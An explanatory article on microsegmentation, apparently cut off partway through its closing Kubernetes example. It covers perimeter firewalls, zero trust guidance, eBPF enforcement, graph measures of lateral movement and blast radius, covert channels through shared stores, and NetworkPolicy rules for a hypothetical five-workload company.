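# Microsegmentation: containing software workloads and AI agents with network and kernel-level policies

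## Workloads, internal traffic and the idea of dividing a network

Microsegmentation limits the damage from a break-in to a computer system. It divides the system into many small zones and lets the software in each zone communicate only with the other software it needs to do its job. An intruder who takes over one program can then reach few other programs. The idea comes from network security, where for a long time the zones were parts of a network and the rules covered only traffic. Many people now use the term more broadly to include rules on what a program may do on the machine where it runs.

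### Processes, machines and workloads

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, disks and network cards and shares them among processes. All other software runs in user space, outside the kernel and with restricted privileges. When a process needs to open a file, start another program or send data over a network, it requests this from the kernel through a system call, and the kernel either carries out the request or refuses it. Since a process can do very little beyond its own memory without a system call, the kernel is a natural place for security checks.

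One physical server usually runs software for many different jobs, which engineers commonly keep apart with virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own complete operating system and kernel. A layer of software underneath, the hypervisor, shares the real hardware among several virtual machines. A container is a lighter alternative, a group of processes to which the kernel gives a private view of files, network and other processes. All the containers on one host use that host's kernel, so an intruder who subverts the kernel from inside one container threatens all of them. An intruder who subverts the kernel of a virtual machine would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the others.

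A workload is a unit of running software with one job. It may be a virtual machine, a container, or a process together with the processes it has started.

### An example with five workloads

Suppose a small company runs a website to which customers upload documents. Five workloads do the work.

| | Workload | Job | Opens connections to |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Web front end | Receives requests from visitors' browsers | A, B |
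| A | Application server | Runs the company's own logic | D, C, B |
| D | Database | Stores customer records | B |
| C | Converter | Turns files uploaded by strangers into a standard format | B |
| B | Backup service | Keeps copies of the other four workloads' data | none |

Data crosses a network in packets, and each packet carries a source address, a destination address and, usually, a port number. The receiving machine uses the port number to determine which program should get the packet. Mail servers conventionally listen on port 25 and encrypted websites on port 443. Once one side opens a connection and the other accepts it, data can flow both ways. So when A opens a connection to C and sends a file, C can return the converted version without opening its own connection.

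Five workloads have twenty possible connections between them, counting W to A and A to W separately. The company needs seven of them: W to A, A to D, A to C, and one to B from each of the other four workloads. The other thirteen serve no purpose in normal operation.

C is the most worrying workload because it reads complicated file formats. Code that does this tends to have bugs, and someone can exploit such a bug by sending a carefully malformed file that makes the converter run their instructions.

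### What a perimeter firewall leaves open

A firewall compares packets with a list of rules and passes or drops them. Firewalls traditionally sit at the perimeter, the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet. In the example, a perimeter firewall would admit outside connections to W on port 443 and drop the rest. This works well against an outsider who tries to connect directly to the database. But it only handles traffic that crosses the boundary, called north-south traffic. A packet from C to D is internal, or east-west, traffic and never passes through the firewall.

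In *Distributed Firewalls* (1999), the security researcher Steven Bellovin wrote that conventional firewalls depend on treating everyone on the inside as trustworthy and everyone outside as a potential enemy. A slide from his later talk, *Moving Application Security* (2005), describes the result as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center".

Suppose an attacker uploads a malformed file to the example company. W passes it to A, and A passes it to C, over connections the company needs. The file triggers a bug in C that lets the attacker run code inside the network. From there the attacker can look for other machines that respond, find D, and try stolen passwords or a known flaw in the database software. B is at least as attractive a target, since it has copies of everything. This spread from the first compromised workload to others in the same system is called lateral movement.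 If nothing restricts internal traffic, the blast radius (roughly, everything the attacker can reach from C) may well be the whole system.

The same thing happens in ordinary office networks. *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, describes a common attack path. An intruder gains access to one workstation or server, lists the systems within reach, and then targets the identity service, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, which manages an organisation's accounts and permissions. With privileged credentials from there, the intruder can move almost anywhere. The US National Security Agency's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) lists lateral movement among the most common techniques that follow a break-in. The agency's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) includes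 "insufficient segmentation" among the persistent problems found in its own attack exercises, defensive reviews and hunts for intruders.

### From network zones to individual hosts

The older remedy is to divide the network into large zones. Administrators put office computers in one zone and servers in another, with a firewall or router between them. They often do this with virtual local area networks (VLANs), a feature of network switches that separates groups of machines as though each group had its own cabling. People write and maintain the rules between zones by hand, and the rules typically refer to ranges of addresses. This division helps against an intruder on an office computer, but it does not separate C from D if both are in the server zone, because machines within a zone can still reach each other freely.

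In 1999, Bellovin proposed moving the firewall onto every machine. An administrator would still write one central policy, in a language for specifying which connections to permit. System management software, like that already used to deliver updates, would send the policy to all hosts, and each host would accept or reject packets accordingly. Hosts would identify one another using cryptographic certificates and IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating network packets. A machine would keep the privileges tied to its certificate wherever it was, which would help employees working from home.

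Bellovin illustrated the gain with email. Mail software had a long record of security bugs, so most sites with firewalls let only a few designated machines receive mail from outside. But inside the firewall, any machine could connect to port 25 on any other. Under the distributed scheme, the mail gateway accepts connections from anyone, and every other internal machine accepts connections on port 25 only from the gateway. An intruder who controls another internal machine can no longer exploit mail bugs on its neighbours. Hosts also have information that a perimeter firewall lacks, such as a record of the queries they have sent. A host can use this record to recognise a genuine reply, whereas a perimeter firewall can only infer whether a reply is genuine from the packet's outward features.

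An intruder with full control of a host can switch off that host's firewall, but not its neighbours'. Bellovin's sample policy also permitted every outgoing connection, so a compromised machine could still send stolen data to any address on the internet.

Virtual machines made the problem of internal traffic worse. When two of them run on the same physical server, packets between them can stay inside that server, where a physical firewall can't inspect them. Some administrators sent this traffic out to a physical firewall over a VLAN and back. A neater solution was to put a firewall in the hypervisor. It can filter each virtual machine's traffic separately, and because it runs outside the virtual machine, an intruder who takes over the machine does not automatically control the firewall.

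### Zero trust and a wider definition

Microsegmentation is now part of a broader philosophy called zero trust, in which an organisation verifies every attempt to use its systems, whether the attempt comes from outside or inside. Veloso (2026), in *Kindervag book charts Zero Trust resilience in AI era*, credits John Kindervag with creating zero trust. Zero trust systems block whatever the policy does not explicitly allow, a rule called default deny. Their designers also assume that break-ins will happen, or already have, and plan to keep the damage small.

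The US government adopted the zero trust philosophy by executive order in May 2021. In a January 2022 memorandum, it instructed civilian agencies to isolate their environments so that an adversary who compromises one application cannot easily move on to others. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 22 of them in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026). Almost all had zero trust plans, but 17 had not fully addressed the federal guidance on planning. Because the audit concerned planning, it is only indirect evidence of how well the agencies' networks would withstand an intruder.

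In July 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian government networks, published *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust*. The guidance starts from the traditional meaning of microsegments as smaller zones or address ranges with more detailed rules. It then widens the term to cover controls in hosts, operating systems, applications, databases and virtualisation platforms. The rules may also use information other than addresses, such as who is requesting access and from what device.

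CISA expects most organisations to need a mixture, because each kind of control has drawbacks:

- Network devices can reuse existing equipment, but may have little information about what is happening inside the machines at either end.
- Software on each host has that information and works wherever the host is, but someone has to install and maintain it everywhere, and some older equipment cannot run it.
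- Controls for containers or virtual machines may fit easily into existing deployments, but can tie an organisation to one product.

CISA offers these as planning considerations and reports no measurements of how well each type stops an intruder.

The Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 definition allows boundaries at a smaller scale, around a single process or an AI agent (a language model in a loop that chooses and carries out actions with tools). It requires that only explicitly authorised communications can take place, whatever product enforces this. The definition covers many kinds of sender and receiver but is still about communication, whereas CISA's wording leaves more room for controls inside the operating system. The disagreement is old, and *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) notes that even "segmentation" has no universally accepted definition in industry or research.

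### Where the decision happens and where it takes effect

CISA separates two functions that a simple firewall combines. The policy decision point works out whether to allow an attempt. The policy enforcement point stands in the way of the attempt and lets it through or blocks it. CISA describes the process in six steps, with a human user as the one asking for access. Applied to the example, with the intruder in C trying to connect to the database, it would run like this:

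1. C tries to open a connection to D, and the attempt arrives at an enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point asks the decision point for a ruling and passes on what it has about C and the connection.
3. The decision point applies the policy rules.
4. Where the rules call for it, the decision point also consults other sources, such as logs, threat intelligence or reports on the state of the machine.
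5. The decision point records its ruling and sends it to the enforcement point.
6. The enforcement point blocks the connection, since nothing in the policy allows C to reach D.

One decision point can serve many enforcement points, so the policy can stay in one place while they block traffic close to each workload. But if the decision point must approve every new connection, its failure can stop legitimate work. The Cloud Security Alliance lists this dependence among the main operational risks of designs that authorise each session in advance. Bellovin's scheme mostly avoided it by sending the policy to the hosts beforehand, which let them decide for themselves but risked their acting on an out-of-date copy.

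### eBPF

Enforcing policies inside the kernel requires adding checks to it. On Linux, developers used to have two ways to do this. They could persuade the kernel's maintainers to change the source code and wait years for the new version to spread, or they could write a kernel module, which could corrupt the whole system if it had a bug. eBPF, a facility of the Linux kernel, offers a third way by running small programs at chosen points inside the kernel, such as when a process makes a certain system call or a packet arrives. The name comes from "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", but eBPF now does more than filter packets, and its developers no longer treat the letters as an abbreviation. Before the kernel attaches an eBPF program, the verifier checks it. *eBPF verifier*, part of the kernel's documentation, describes two steps. The verifier first examines the possible routes through the program,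 looking for forbidden loops and code that can never run. It then simulates execution along the possible paths, tracking the values each storage location could hold. It rejects a program that might, for example, read past the end of a packet because it never compares its position with the packet's length. A compiler then translates accepted programs into machine code so that they run fast.

*eBPF Documentation*, the project's introductory guide, describes the verifier as a safety tool that does not inspect programs' behavior for security. A program that blocks or allows the wrong connections can therefore pass. This is one reason Linux normally lets only privileged processes load eBPF programs.

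eBPF itself also has bugs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected vulnerabilities from kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public vulnerability records. The largest share arose at runtime, after verification, when programs interact with live kernel objects and concurrent activity. Fewer came from the verifier and the compiler. These counts cover only known bugs, and the study also concluded that a widely used testing tool explores eBPF rather narrowly, so the true distribution could be different.

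Security products use eBPF despite all this. *eBPF for the Infrastructure Platform* (Green, 2025), a Linux Foundation paper openly enthusiastic about the technology, describes how filters attached to each machine's network interfaces together form a distributed firewall that enforces microsegmentation. This design is close to the one Bellovin proposed in 1999. Developers also use eBPF to control system calls and other actions inside the kernel, whereas Bellovin's firewall only filtered messages between machines.

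## What a segment is and how to measure what it contains

A segment is one or more workloads with a policy-controlled boundary around them. There may be no checks inside the boundary, so the goal of microsegmentation is to limit each segment to a single workload or a few that depend on one another.

CISA describes segments whose boundaries follow an application's workflow and shift from moment to moment. For segments of any size, it advises organisations to work out how an adversary could bypass a boundary and to monitor any route they can't block.

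### Subnets, sandboxes and air gaps

A subnet is a range of network addresses that routers treat as a unit. A subnet is also a segment if a firewall filters traffic at its edge. But many routers forward traffic freely between subnets, so putting two machines in different subnets does not by itself isolate them. A segment can also span several subnets or contain only one of the workloads in a subnet.

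A sandbox restricts what a program can do on the machine where it runs, such as which files it can open, but may still let the program connect to any other machine. Under CISA's broad definition of microsegmentation, a sandbox can form part of a segment's boundary. The example company's converter C might run in a sandbox that hides the host's files, while a separate network rule lets C connect only to the backup service B.

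An air-gapped system has no network connection to other systems, so people have to carry data across, for instance on a USB drive. A segment usually has some permitted connections, because its workloads serve other workloads. C would be useless if the application server A couldn't send it files. Even a policy that blocks every connection is weaker than an air gap, since someone may later change the policy or find a bug in the enforcement point.

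### Counting what an intruder can reach

A directed graph of the permitted connections shows how much a set of boundaries contains. Each workload is a point, and each arrow runs from a workload that may open a connection to the one that may accept it. A workload's direct exposure is the number of other workloads its arrows lead to. Its transitive reach is the number of other workloads it can get to by following any number of arrows. One can find this by listing the workloads one step away, adding those one step away from them, and continuing until nothing new appears.

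The blast radius of a workload is the set of workloads and data that an intruder who has taken it over can reach, directly or in several steps. If the intruder can take over anything they can connect to, the blast radius includes the starting workload, everything within its transitive reach, and all the data they hold. This pessimistic assumption gives a useful upper limit on how far the intruder can spread along permitted connections.

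With no segmentation, the example's five workloads have 20 permitted connections and 20 reachable pairs (counting C to D and D to C separately). The company could instead allow only the seven connections it needs, none of which B opens. If it also let B connect back to the other four workloads, so that B could restore their files after a failure, that would add four connections.

| Workload | Direct exposure, B only receives | Transitive reach, B only receives | Direct exposure, B can connect back | Transitive reach, B can connect back |
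|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (web front end) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A (application server) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D (database) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C (converter) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B (backup service) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Cutting the connections from 20 to 11 leaves every pair reachable, because every workload can connect to B and B can connect to every workload. Any intruder who can take over B can therefore go anywhere. The 11-connection policy still has some value, because an intruder in C has to go through B to reach D, and might fail or trip an alarm there. Removing the last four connections helps far more, because it reduces the reachable pairs from 20 to 9.

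The company can still restore files under the stricter policy if each workload opens a connection to B and fetches its own copies. Services like B that many workloads share deserve the closest attention, and the direction in which they open connections can matter more than how many connections the policy permits elsewhere.

The count of 9 may understate the exposure for two reasons. First, B holds copies of the other workloads' data, so an intruder who gets from C to B may get the customer records without reaching D. C's transitive reach is one workload, but its blast radius could include nearly all of the company's data. Second, C cannot open a connection to A, but it returns converted files over connections that A opened, and a malformed file could exploit a bug in A. If every reply counted as an arrow, all 20 pairs would be reachable again, so the analyst has to judge which replies are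 dangerous enough to include.

A simpler measure ignores paths. Dube defines "segmentedness" as the share of pairs of machines that policy bars from connecting directly. Dube published this measure as an independent researcher but gives a Cisco affiliation in *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026). Administrators can estimate segmentedness from a small random sample of pairs. With M sampled pairs, the 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 ÷ (2√M), which falls below 0.1 once M reaches 97, regardless of the network's size.

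Dube treats connections as symmetric, so the example has ten pairs. Policy permits seven of them, which gives a segmentedness of 0.3. Letting B connect back raises the number of reachable pairs from 9 to 20 but leaves the score at 0.3. Dube acknowledges that the measure ignores movement in several steps and the position of hubs. A network with a high score can also have a good deal of direct exposure. Dube calculates that even if none of the 97 sampled pairs can connect, up to 1.5% of all pairs might be able to, given a prior expectation of about 1%. In a network of 10,000 machines, that would be about 150 neighbours per machine.

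### Connections and reach in two real organisations

In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) applied graph measures to the networks of a university and a life-care organisation. Three of the four authors worked at Macquarie University and the fourth at ditno, which sells microsegmentation software. The team used the firewall rules to identify the connections permitted after segmentation. It assumed that before segmentation every host could connect to every other host on any port. The 90,000 connections in the flat university network are 300 × 300, which includes a connection from each host to itself.

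| | University | Life-care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 300 | 238 |
| Connections before (assumed) | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Connections after | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall when each connection counts once per permitted port | 99.92% | 99.78% |
| Average shortest path after (1 before) | 2.14 | 2.17 |
| Fall in reachable pairs | 5.6% | 27.3% |

After segmentation, the average university host could connect directly to 13 or 14 others. But an intruder starting from that host could still reach roughly 280 of the other 299 by moving through intermediate hosts, in at most three steps.

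If one of 300 hosts were a central server with a two-way connection to each of the others, and no other connections existed, the network would have 598 connections, under 1% of the possible number, and every host could still reach every other through the server. The segmented university network had several such central hosts, with unusually many outgoing connections that Basta and colleagues traced to common management services, such as Active Directory, backup, time and name lookup. They attribute the university's smaller fall in reachable pairs to the larger number of these services there. They also conclude that risk depends on the number of permitted connections, but this fits their data poorly, because the two organisations removed almost the same share of connections and ended up with very different reach.

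Not every path in such a graph is a practical attack. For example, a time server that accepts one small kind of request may be very hard to take over. For the university, the team therefore also built an attack graph, which combines the firewall rules with the results of a vulnerability scan to list the sequences of steps that could give an intruder control of a host. It had no scan for the life-care organisation. The number of shortest attack paths fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, and their average length doubled from 5 steps to 10. But the very shortest still had 2 steps, and the number of 2-step paths fell only from 359 to 265. The team also used the graph and standard severity scores for the known flaws to compute the risk of compromise, which fell by about 20% on average.

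These results are compatible because the measures depend on different things. The number of paths drops steeply because the choices at each step multiply, so removing most of them at every step removes nearly all the combinations. The minimum length depends only on the shortest route, so one exposed, vulnerable host is enough to keep it at 2. The risk score depends partly on how serious the flaws are, and segmentation doesn't fix them. One host in the study had the same four known vulnerabilities before and after segmentation. The number of configuration facts that could contribute to an attack on it, most of them permitted connections, fell from 38 to 3, but the computed chance that an intruder could run code there fell only from 0.8 to 0.64.

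The paper's headline figure is an improvement of 60% to 90%. It omits the 20% fall in risk and the small falls in reachability, which are arguably the figures closest to what a defender wants to know.

The assumption that the network started fully open is fairly plausible. Zero Networks' *2026 Lateral Movement Exposure Report* (2026), which draws on activity in 312 live enterprise networks, reports that one compromised host can reach 85% of internal systems on the first hop. In Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study 2025* (2025), more than 90% of organisations reported some segmentation, though Akamai considers that in most cases it only separates high-level zones. Both companies sell segmentation products and have an interest in making networks look open. But even if the university had started at 85% of possible connections, its connections would have fallen by about 95%. The assumption about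 ports is harder to defend because few hosts listen on anywhere near 65,535 ports, so I would give the 99.9% figure little weight.

 

Organisations also use far fewer connections than they permit. In the recorded enterprise traffic that Dube analysed, even the densest network used only about 10% of its possible connections over several days. An allow-list could block many of the rest without disrupting normal work.

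### Weighting connections and paths

Some permitted connections are much more useful to an intruder than others. A remote login service such as SSH gives anyone with a valid password a place to run commands, whereas a database port usually accepts only queries. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, build this difference into the graph. Both work for ColorTokens, a microsegmentation vendor. They give each service a "pivot potential" between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that an intruder can use it to move onward, and calculate as follows:

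1. Any machine that the intruder can connect to directly counts as compromised with probability 1.
2. For each further step, multiply the probability of having reached the intermediate machine by the pivot potential of the next connection.
3. If two routes lead to the same machine with probabilities p and q, combine them as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

In their three-machine example, a web server and an application server can connect to each other, and the application server can also connect to a database. The connection to the database has a pivot potential of 0.3, so an intruder on the web server reaches the database in two steps with probability 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Averaged over all six ordered pairs of different machines, the probability of compromise is 0.55. Counting reachable pairs alone would give 4 out of 6, or 0.67. If the average also includes the machine where the intruder starts, the expected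 share of the network compromised is 70%.

The same method distinguishes two versions of the example company's 11-connection policy that have the same plain graph. Suppose B restores the database's files over SSH, which has a pivot potential of 0.9. An intruder in C then reaches D in two steps with probability 0.9. If B instead uses a narrow restore protocol with a potential of 0.2, the probability falls to 0.2.

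The accuracy of these numbers depends on the potentials, which someone has to choose. The third step also assumes that routes succeed or fail independently. Tyagi and Murugesan recognise that one stolen password that works on many machines breaks this assumption. They also apply their first step inconsistently. In a second illustration, they multiply 0.1 by 0.2 to get a probability of 0.02, but their rule gives 0.2. The method seems more useful for ranking connections to remove than for predicting how much of a network an intruder would take over.

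The graph can also include shared accounts. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) links users, hosts and applications in a single model. Without countermeasures, an intruder in this model could compromise more than half of the hosts. Segmentation and hardening together greatly reduced that share, but the result does not show how much segmentation would have achieved alone.

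Simulations can also account for how fast an attack spreads and how much segmentation burdens ordinary communication. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes AVAIL, a simulation in which malware spreads at a set rate through a network divided into enclaves. Smaller enclaves slow the spread and make cleaning up less disruptive, but they add overhead to ordinary communication between enclaves, so the best degree of segmentation depends on the network's purpose. In *Simulation of Multi-Stage Attack and Defense Mechanisms in Smart Grids* (2024), an attacker in a flat electricity-grid network moves up from field devices to the systems that run operations. Firewalls between zones confine the attacker to one zone, where they try to compromise as many devices as possible, hoping to push the grid into a critical state. A small blast radius can therefore still include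 important devices.

All these models build paths out of single connections, but a defender might want to permit some paths and forbid others that use the same connections. *eMicro* (Putra, Bajaber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from several universities and IBM Research, gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose web front end regularly fetches access tokens from a credential service. An attacker sends the front end a request that tricks it into contacting the credential service on the attacker's behalf. A rule that permits the front end to contact the credential service can't distinguish this connection from a regular fetch.

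The system attaches a compact label to each request that records the chain of services behind it. eBPF programs in the kernel pass the label along and check whether the policy permits the next step after that chain. On a test application with 27 services, the system blocked all the malicious flows tested and added less than 10 microseconds per request. In the example company, such a policy could let B connect to D only when an administrator's restore request had started the chain. The path from C through B to D would then fail, even though the policy permits both of its connections. The method requires an intact kernel and someone who knows which chains are legitimate.

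### Attacks on segmented test networks

Graph measures do not show how long a skilled intruder would take. *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* (2020) reports a test in which an attack team from Bishop Fox, a security firm, tried to reach a database of fake personal records in a network of about 100 workloads. Illumio, a microsegmentation vendor, paid for the test and built the network, and Bishop Fox describes the two companies as partners in the work. The attackers started from one machine open to the internet and did not know which policy was in force.

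| Policy | Time to reach the records | Connections blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No segmentation | 0.5 hours | 0 |
| Production separated from development | 1.5 hours | 16,902 |
| Each application separated | 2.25 hours | 64,033 |
| Each tier within an application separated | 4.75 hours | 181,772 |

The attackers reached the records every time. Under the strictest policy, their first approach failed, and they had to search again until they found a server with access to new targets. Stricter policies also gave defenders more blocked connections to notice, but the test did not include defenders who acted on these signals, so it measured delay rather than containment.

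Every machine in the test accepted the same login credentials, with full administrative rights, so the attackers never had to steal a second password or exploit a flaw. A real intruder might take much longer, or get stuck. The team's first attempt on the unsegmented network took 4 hours, but Bishop Fox used the 0.5 hours from a repeat run as the baseline. By then the attackers knew the network, so the later times probably understate what a newcomer would need. Bishop Fox timed only one run for each stricter policy, so the exact ratios mean little.

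Bishop Fox calculated the report's figure of 11 hours, for a network of 1,000 workloads with each application separated, by adding up the scans as though they had run one after another. This made the result comparable with those for the smaller networks. The attackers actually scanned from several machines at once and finished in 1 hour and 51 minutes. An intruder who didn't mind being noticed could do the same.

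*Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network* (Ankrah, 2026), published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, comes closer to measuring containment. It compares a flat Windows network with two stricter versions, one that permits only the services each system depends on and another that also restricts administrative access by identity and role. Ankrah timed containment from the first unauthorised attempts that the defences detected, and found that segmentation materially reduced reachability and shortened containment, with a manageable loss of performance.

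Evidence from real incidents is weaker. The *Segmentation Report* is a survey by Cisco, which sells segmentation products. Organisations that had fully implemented both large-scale segmentation and microsegmentation reported taking an average of 20 days to contain and recover from a breach, compared with 29 days for the others. Organisations that fully implement both may well also have larger security teams and better backups, so segmentation may not be the reason for the difference.

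### Workloads that share a store

Under the example's seven-connection policy, C and D are in separate segments, with no path between them in either direction. But both write to B, which is enough to raise a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) restates Lampson's setting, in which a customer gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else, and the owner must receive a copy of the bill. Lampson asked whether anyone could guarantee that none of the customer's data reaches the owner while the system remains fully useful. The program can hide data in the exact amount of the bill, for instance by using the last two digits to pass on two digits of an account number each time. Lampson suspected that closing every such channel might be impossible in even moderately complicated systems. Where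 a channel has to stay, he suggested reducing how much information it can carry as far as the system's usefulness permits.

*A Taxonomy for Attack Patterns on Information Flows in Component-Based Operating Systems* (2014) applies Lampson's division of channels into legitimate, storage and covert channels to isolated programs on shared hardware. The kernel governs only the legitimate channels. The backup service has similar gaps. If B keeps all backups in one folder that every workload can read, C can read the customer records that D wrote there. If C can also overwrite files there, an intruder in C can replace one of D's backups with a malformed file and wait for D to restore it. The attack then reaches D even though the policy never permitted a connection from C to D.

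Giving each workload a private area on B closes both of these routes, but a slower one may remain if an intruder controls programs in both C and D and B reports free disk space to its clients. The program in D can store a large file to signal a 1 and delete it to signal a 0, while the program in C checks the free space once a minute. This would carry at most 60 bits an hour, too little for a whole database but enough for a short password or key.

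So a boundary that checks connections can still let information through. To include indirect flows in the blast radius, an analyst can draw a second graph, with an arrow from one workload or store to another wherever the second can receive information from the first. With a shared folder, this graph has a path from D through B to C, which the same counting procedure will find. The procedure will find the free-space signal only if the analyst drew an arrow for it.

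Computer scientists have developed stricter properties for such cases. According to *Cocoon* (2023), Dorothy Denning introduced a formal structure for information-flow policies in 1976. Data and the places that can receive it carry security labels, and the policy specifies which labels information may flow between. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) describes Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's noninterference property, under which activity in one part of a system must not be detectable from another part unless the policy allows it. In its pure form, noninterference forbids all flow between the parts, which would rule out even the free-space signal. John Rushby's later version, intransitive noninterference, can allow information to flow through an approved intermediary. The company could then let D send information to B, and B to C, provided that information from D reaches C only through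 B.

This puts a lot of trust in B. It would have to keep the private areas separate and give each workload a fixed quota, so that one workload's use of space doesn't affect what another sees. Even then, a busy D might slow B's responses to C, and C could detect the delay by timing them.

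## How a policy names workloads and states what they may do

Under default deny, a policy is an allow-list, which states what each workload may do. A deny-list names the forbidden connections and lets the rest through. The example company could describe the same boundaries either way, by permitting its seven connections or by forbidding the other thirteen. But a sixth workload would add ten possible connections, which an allow-list would block until someone permitted them and a deny-list would let through until someone noticed and blocked them.

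If the company leaves a connection it needs out of an allow-list, a job fails and somebody complains, but a connection it doesn't need breaks nothing and can stay on the list for years. Allow-lists therefore probably grow looser over time unless someone reviews them.

### Addresses, labels and cryptographic identities

Enforcing a rule such as "C may connect to B" requires a way to identify C and B. The oldest way is by network address, which works well while each machine keeps its address, but containers usually don't keep theirs. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers, starts, moves and replaces them automatically across a group of machines called a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. A replacement pod typically gets a new address, and the old one may later go to a different workload. A rule that lets C's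 old address connect to B could then let that workload connect to B.

*Network Policies*, in the official Kubernetes 1.35 documentation, recommends address rules only for systems outside the cluster because pod addresses are "ephemeral and unpredictable." Even for outside systems, equipment at the cluster's edge often rewrites addresses, so a rule may check a load balancer's address instead of the original sender's.

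A label is a key and a value attached to a workload, such as `app: converter`. The rule mentions only the label, and the system tracks which pods carry it and their current addresses. A label does not prove what a workload is, because anyone with permission to create pods can usually label them as they like. An intruder who controls only the program in C normally lacks that permission, but one who steals the credentials of the company's deployment tool could start a new pod, label it as the application server, and connect to the database.

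Workloads can also share a label by accident. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in Thanos, a storage system for monitoring data, where the user-facing component and the internal query component had the same label. An intruder in either one could listen on the right port and receive some of the requests meant for the other. Kubernetes has no built-in check for accidentally shared labels.

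Administrators can limit who can create which objects with an admission controller, which checks each request to create or change an object and rejects those that break its rules. *Implementation of New Security Features in CMSWEB Kubernetes Cluster at CERN* (Ali, Imran and colleagues, 2024) describes one in a cluster that serves a particle physics experiment, where it accepts software packages only from the experiment's own repository. A similar rule could reserve the application server's label for one trusted account.

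A cryptographic identity is harder to fake. The workload holds a private key, and a certificate from a trusted authority ties that key to the workload's name. When two workloads connect, each proves that it holds its key. In guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Chandramouli, Butcher and Chetal (2021) treat this mutual authentication and a flexible system of access rules as the two critical requirements for applications made of many small services.

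Both authentication and access rules are necessary. *Automatic Policy Generation for Inter-Service Access Control of Microservices* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical application in which an intruder takes over the logging service and asks the patient-records service for data. Authentication succeeds because the logging service has a genuine certificate. Only a rule that names the diagnosis service as the sole permitted caller stops the request.

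If the intruder had taken over the diagnosis service instead, that rule would have let them in. An intruder inside a workload can use its identity without stealing the key. If they copy the key, they may be able to use it from elsewhere until it expires. Replacing keys more often shortens that period, but does little against an intruder who stays inside the workload and receives each new key.

Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025), in *Enabling Network Policy Enforcement in Service Meshes*, consider what happens when a key is stolen in a simpler scheme. Each workload has a 32-bit key that the system gives only to its permitted senders. A thief who has the key and a permitted sender's addresses can get packets accepted, but the replies go to that sender, so the thief never sees them. This keeps the thief from reading data, but a single message that needs no reply could still do damage before the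 system changes the key.

### Permitting a request instead of a whole connection

Many policies specify only which destinations and ports a workload may reach. This can be too coarse, because one service often offers several operations on the same port. *Meshlib* (2026) gives the example of a login service that needs one operation of a user-management service. An intruder who takes over the login service can use the permitted connection to reach the other operations too.

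More detailed policies can name the type of request and the resource. A sample policy from Li and colleagues lets version 1 of the diagnosis service read but not change records under the path `/patients/`. The example company could use such a rule to let C upload files to its own folder on the backup service B but not read the database's folder. The enforcement point then has to parse the requests, and someone has to update the rules whenever the application's requests change.

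### The rules of a Kubernetes network policy

Kubernetes' standard format, NetworkPolicy, works with destinations and ports. It identifies pods by label and outside systems by address range. Policies belong to a namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster. Four rules determine what they do:

1. A pod is open until a policy selects it. This holds separately for incoming connections (ingress) and outgoing ones (egress). Once a policy selects a pod for one direction, the pod can have only the listed connections in that direction.
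2. Policies add up. If several select the same pod, it may have any connection that at least one of them allows. Their order makes no difference.
3. Both ends must allow a connection between two pods, the sender through its egress rules and the receiver through its ingress rules. An end that no policy selects allows everything. Replies need no rule of their own.
4. A network plug-in has to enforce the policies, because Kubernetes itself only stores them.

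Under the second rule, no policy can take away what another grants. If someone adds a policy that allows all incoming connections to C, perhaps while troubleshooting, C's other ingress policies have no effect until someone removes the new one.

The fourth rule can leave a cluster open without warning. If the plug-in doesn't support policies, Kubernetes still accepts them, but they have no effect. Farkiani and colleagues cite Flannel as a plug-in that ignores them. An administrator who sees the policies listed may well believe the cluster is segmented. A simple way to check is to try a connection that the policies forbid.

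The format has other gaps. A pod can always exchange traffic with the machine it runs on, and policies usually don't apply to pods that use that machine's own network address. According to Kubernetes, whether a new policy closes connections that are already open depends on the plug-in. A company that tightens C's policy after an alarm may therefore leave the intruder's current session running.

### A policy for the converter

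The converter C needs to accept files from the application server A and send copies to B, and the policy below permits both. The port numbers and most labels are invented for the example, and Kubernetes ignores the comments after each `#`.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1   # version of the format
kind: NetworkPolicy                # type of object
metadata:
  name: converter-policy           # name for administrators
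  namespace: website               # where the policy applies
spec:
  podSelector:                     # select pods with this label
    matchLabels:
      app: converter
  policyTypes:                     # restrict both directions
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:                         # permitted incoming connections
  - from:
    - podSelector:                 # from A
        matchLabels:
          app: application-server
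    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8080                   # to this port on C
  egress:                          # permitted outgoing connections
  - to:
    - podSelector:                 # to B
        matchLabels:
          app: backup
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8443                   # on this port of B
  - to:                            # to the name service
    - namespaceSelector:
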